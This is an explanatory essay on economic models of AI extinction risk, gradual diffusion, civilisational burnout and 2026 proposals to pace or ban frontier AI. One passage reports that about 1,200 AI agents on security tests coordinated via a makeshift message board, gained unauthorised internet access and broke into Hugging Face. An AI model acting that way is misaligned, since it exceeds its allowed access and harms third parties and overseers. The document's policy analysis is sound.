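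Aschenbrenner and Trammell's second reason for favouring growth is that richer people pay more for safety. As people get richer, an extra dollar adds less to their lives, while staying alive becomes more valuable because they enjoy each year more. Risk might therefore rise while a society is poor and inventive, then fall as it spends more on protection. Economists have described a similar pattern for pollution, called the environmental Kuznets curve.

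Total risk will stay limited only if safety spending reduces danger faster than growth adds to it, and if governments act on what people are willing to pay for safety. If governments respond too slowly, a society could acquire dangerous technology before it spends its new wealth on protection.

Charles Jones reached a more cautious result in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. People can stop using it at any time and keep the higher income without further risk. They should stop when the loss from another year's risk equals the gain from another year's growth.

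Jones assumed that a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption. When that ratio reaches 10, a 1% risk of death cancels out the benefit of 10% growth, and people should stop pursuing growth that carries this risk. How soon this happens depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| *γ* | How long to use AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
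|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.4 | 9.6 years | 2.6-fold | 9% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3-fold | 2% |

US government guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use a *γ* of 1.4, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. At this value, people would accept a 9% risk of extinction to multiply their present income by 2.6. With *γ* at 2 or more, even infinite consumption would justify only a limited risk, because utility approaches a ceiling.

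The result changes greatly if AI also saves lives. If it cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, and people discounted their future years by 1% annually, then even with no rise in income they would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25%. Extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra goods do. Jones's model mainly counts the interests of people alive now, so, like the person-affecting view, it can justify a high risk of extinction.

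The two models differ mainly in what happens to the danger when growth stops. In Jones's model the danger stops too, so a society can keep its gains without facing further risk. In Aschenbrenner and Trammell's main case, the existing dangers remain. AI could combine both kinds of risk, since training a much more capable system is dangerous, and widespread, poorly secured systems would remain a danger even if development stopped.

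Both models also assume that a single decision-maker sets policy for society as a whole. A company or country in a race gets much of the benefit of moving fast but bears only part of the risk, so it would move faster than is optimal in either model. Whether faster growth makes society safer or puts it in more danger could therefore depend on how well companies and countries coordinate.

### Gradual diffusion

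A sudden transition may not happen. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They argue that AI methods can improve very quickly without much speeding up the development of useful products or the adoption of those products. Factory owners, for example, got the full benefit of electric motors only after redesigning their buildings and production lines, which took decades.

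Adoption tends to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that American hospitals bought to detect sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. In use, it missed two thirds of cases. Such failures make hospitals careful, which limits the harm a faulty system can do. On this view, governments should make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, because people will have time to find and correct most problems.

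The economic data up to 2026 fit gradual diffusion, but they are also compatible with a later acceleration. Gradual diffusion protects people only from harms that depend on someone adopting an AI system. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 did not depend on adoption by hospitals or factories. About 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents were supposed to complete separate computer-security tests. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

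Diffusion may also happen in bursts. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines in which a technology spread rapidly once it became good enough to be worth buying. Productivity then rose fast in the businesses that adopted it, but the gains soon ended. An economy could therefore have sudden transitions in one industry after another while its total output grew fairly steadily. Workers in each industry might have little time to adjust, but governments could learn from the first industries before the last ones changed.

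### Civilisations that collapse or choose to stop

Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett suggested in a 2022 paper, *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, that super-exponential growth might destroy the civilisations that achieve it. They based this on research into cities by Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues. A city with twice the population of another tends to have more than twice the economic output. If output is proportional to population to the power 1.15, doubling the population raises output per person by about 11%.

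If a city uses this output to grow, its growth rate is proportional to its size to the power 0.15, and its size becomes infinite after a finite time. That time is 1/(0.15*g*), where *g* is the current growth rate. It is about 220 years at 3% a year and about 67 years at 10%.

No city can grow forever, because it would run out of energy and materials. Bettencourt and West argued that major innovations can restart growth by changing the conditions for it, but that each one must arrive sooner than the last. Wong and Bartlett extended this argument to a planet whose people are so closely connected that they behave like one city. They argued that such a civilisation eventually collapses when an innovation comes too late, which they call burnout, unless its people notice the danger and give up endless growth in favour of stability, which they call homeostatic awakening.

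Either outcome might explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. Those that burn out disappear, and those that choose stability have no reason to settle the galaxy or surround their stars with solar collectors. Wong and Bartlett added that a civilisation close to burnout would use a great deal of energy, so it might be the easiest kind to detect.

The evidence for this is weak. The city data mostly come from comparing different cities at the same date, so they don't show that one city would follow the same curve as it grew. Researchers have also found that the exponent can change depending on where they draw a city's boundaries. Cities trade with the land around them and attract people from elsewhere, which a planet can't do.

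A growth formula with a finite-time singularity, where the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, does not imply collapse. World population once followed such a curve and left it without a collapse or a collective decision to stop growing. The same could happen to energy use or economic output.

The conjecture can explain the absence of visible aliens only if it holds for almost every civilisation, because a single one that avoided both outcomes could spread across a galaxy, or between galaxies if Armstrong and Sandberg are right. A simpler explanation is that intelligent life is rare. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that scientists are so uncertain about how often life and intelligence arise that an empty sky should not surprise anyone. If they are right, we can infer little about the dangers of rapid growth from the absence of visible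 aliens.

Wong and Bartlett's more useful idea is that a civilisation might choose to stop growing even though it could continue. Several proposals in 2026 would require people to make a much smaller version of that choice.

### Attempts to slow AI down in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way for AI companies and governments to jointly slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI (Quartz, 2026). In September its chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group might take over computers across the internet.

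Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. His plan has three steps:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
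3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to check that everyone complies.

Sam Altman said he agreed and that OpenAI had been discussing the same question, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The United States and China have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small step towards cooperation.

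#### Speed limits

In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Companies would have to wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted one of 14 days. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

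A waiting period sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. If each generation doubled AI's capability and training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow four generations a year and a 16-fold gain, while a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations and a gain of about 67 million-fold. The largest training runs now take three months or more, so a 14-day wait adds at most about 15% to a cycle. It would slow progress much more if cycles became short, but it would still be far too weak a limit.

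A company could also get around such a rule by improving the software around an old model instead of training a new one. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026). Two researchers at the AI Futures Project warned that official approval could make dangerous work look safe, because nobody can yet reliably measure a model's future dangers.

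Evaluators inside companies could help with that problem, but only if they have enough access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that companies have not given evaluators the full access that Amodei promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

#### Monitoring and steering automated research

Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to prepare controls before they need them. Companies would first have to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their models are improving and what incidents occur, and outside auditors would check the reports. Without these checked reports, a company could automate most of its research before anyone outside knew.

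Governments could then limit how fast capabilities rise, or develop ways to pause particular research programs in a data centre. Chan and colleagues also suggest running risky systems on networks with no outside connection. They recognise that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. Their proposals would be useful even if no intelligence explosion happened, because the reports would show whether one was likely. Limits on research would have greater downsides, so it makes sense to tie them to what the reports show.

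#### A ban on superintelligence

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. According to Common Dreams, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until the United States had comprehensive federal rules. Congress has not passed it.

A ban avoids the need to judge each new model, but someone must still decide which systems it covers. That is hard because models are already better than any person at some tasks and worse than most people at others. A ban in one country would do little if other countries kept developing the banned systems. Vinge argued in 1993 that the advantages of automation are so great that any prohibition would merely ensure that someone else got the technology first.

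Vinge's argument is weaker while only a few companies can build the most advanced systems. These companies need huge numbers of specialised chips, which governments can track more easily than software. Amodei nevertheless considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might take the lead and people would lose AI's benefits. The first reason applies to a pause by one side, but much less to an agreement that covers every leading country and that inspectors could verify.

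#### How much a few years would buy

Smith objects on Noahpinion that a slowdown would only delay an intelligence explosion. If one would otherwise begin in 2032, halving the pace of progress would delay it until about 2037. If it would otherwise begin in 2028, the delay would be only about two years. He thinks that only a complete halt would prevent an explosion, and that no government could achieve such a halt. He also expects that once progress became super-exponential, human research on controlling AI would immediately fall behind.

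He doubts that an explosion is the right thing to worry about. Steady progress could make machines superhuman at most tasks fairly soon without one. Rules that apply only when research starts to accelerate might therefore take effect too late or not at all.

Smith's arithmetic is right, but a short delay can still be valuable. On Bostrom's view in *Astronomical Waste*, almost any reduction in extinction risk would justify the delay. The person-affecting view requires a larger reduction. If advanced AI would have prevented every death, a two-year delay would have to reduce the risk by about 1.4 percentage points to save as many present lives as were lost by waiting. If AI would have prevented fewer deaths, a smaller reduction would be enough.

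Whether two years could achieve that depends on whether safety research on today's models still works on much more capable ones. Smith thinks it would stop working in an intelligence explosion. Amodei thinks current models are now similar enough to dangerous ones that researchers can learn from them how to make later systems safe. A slowdown would give researchers time to test whether their methods still work on several generations of gradually more capable models, before AI was doing most of the research.
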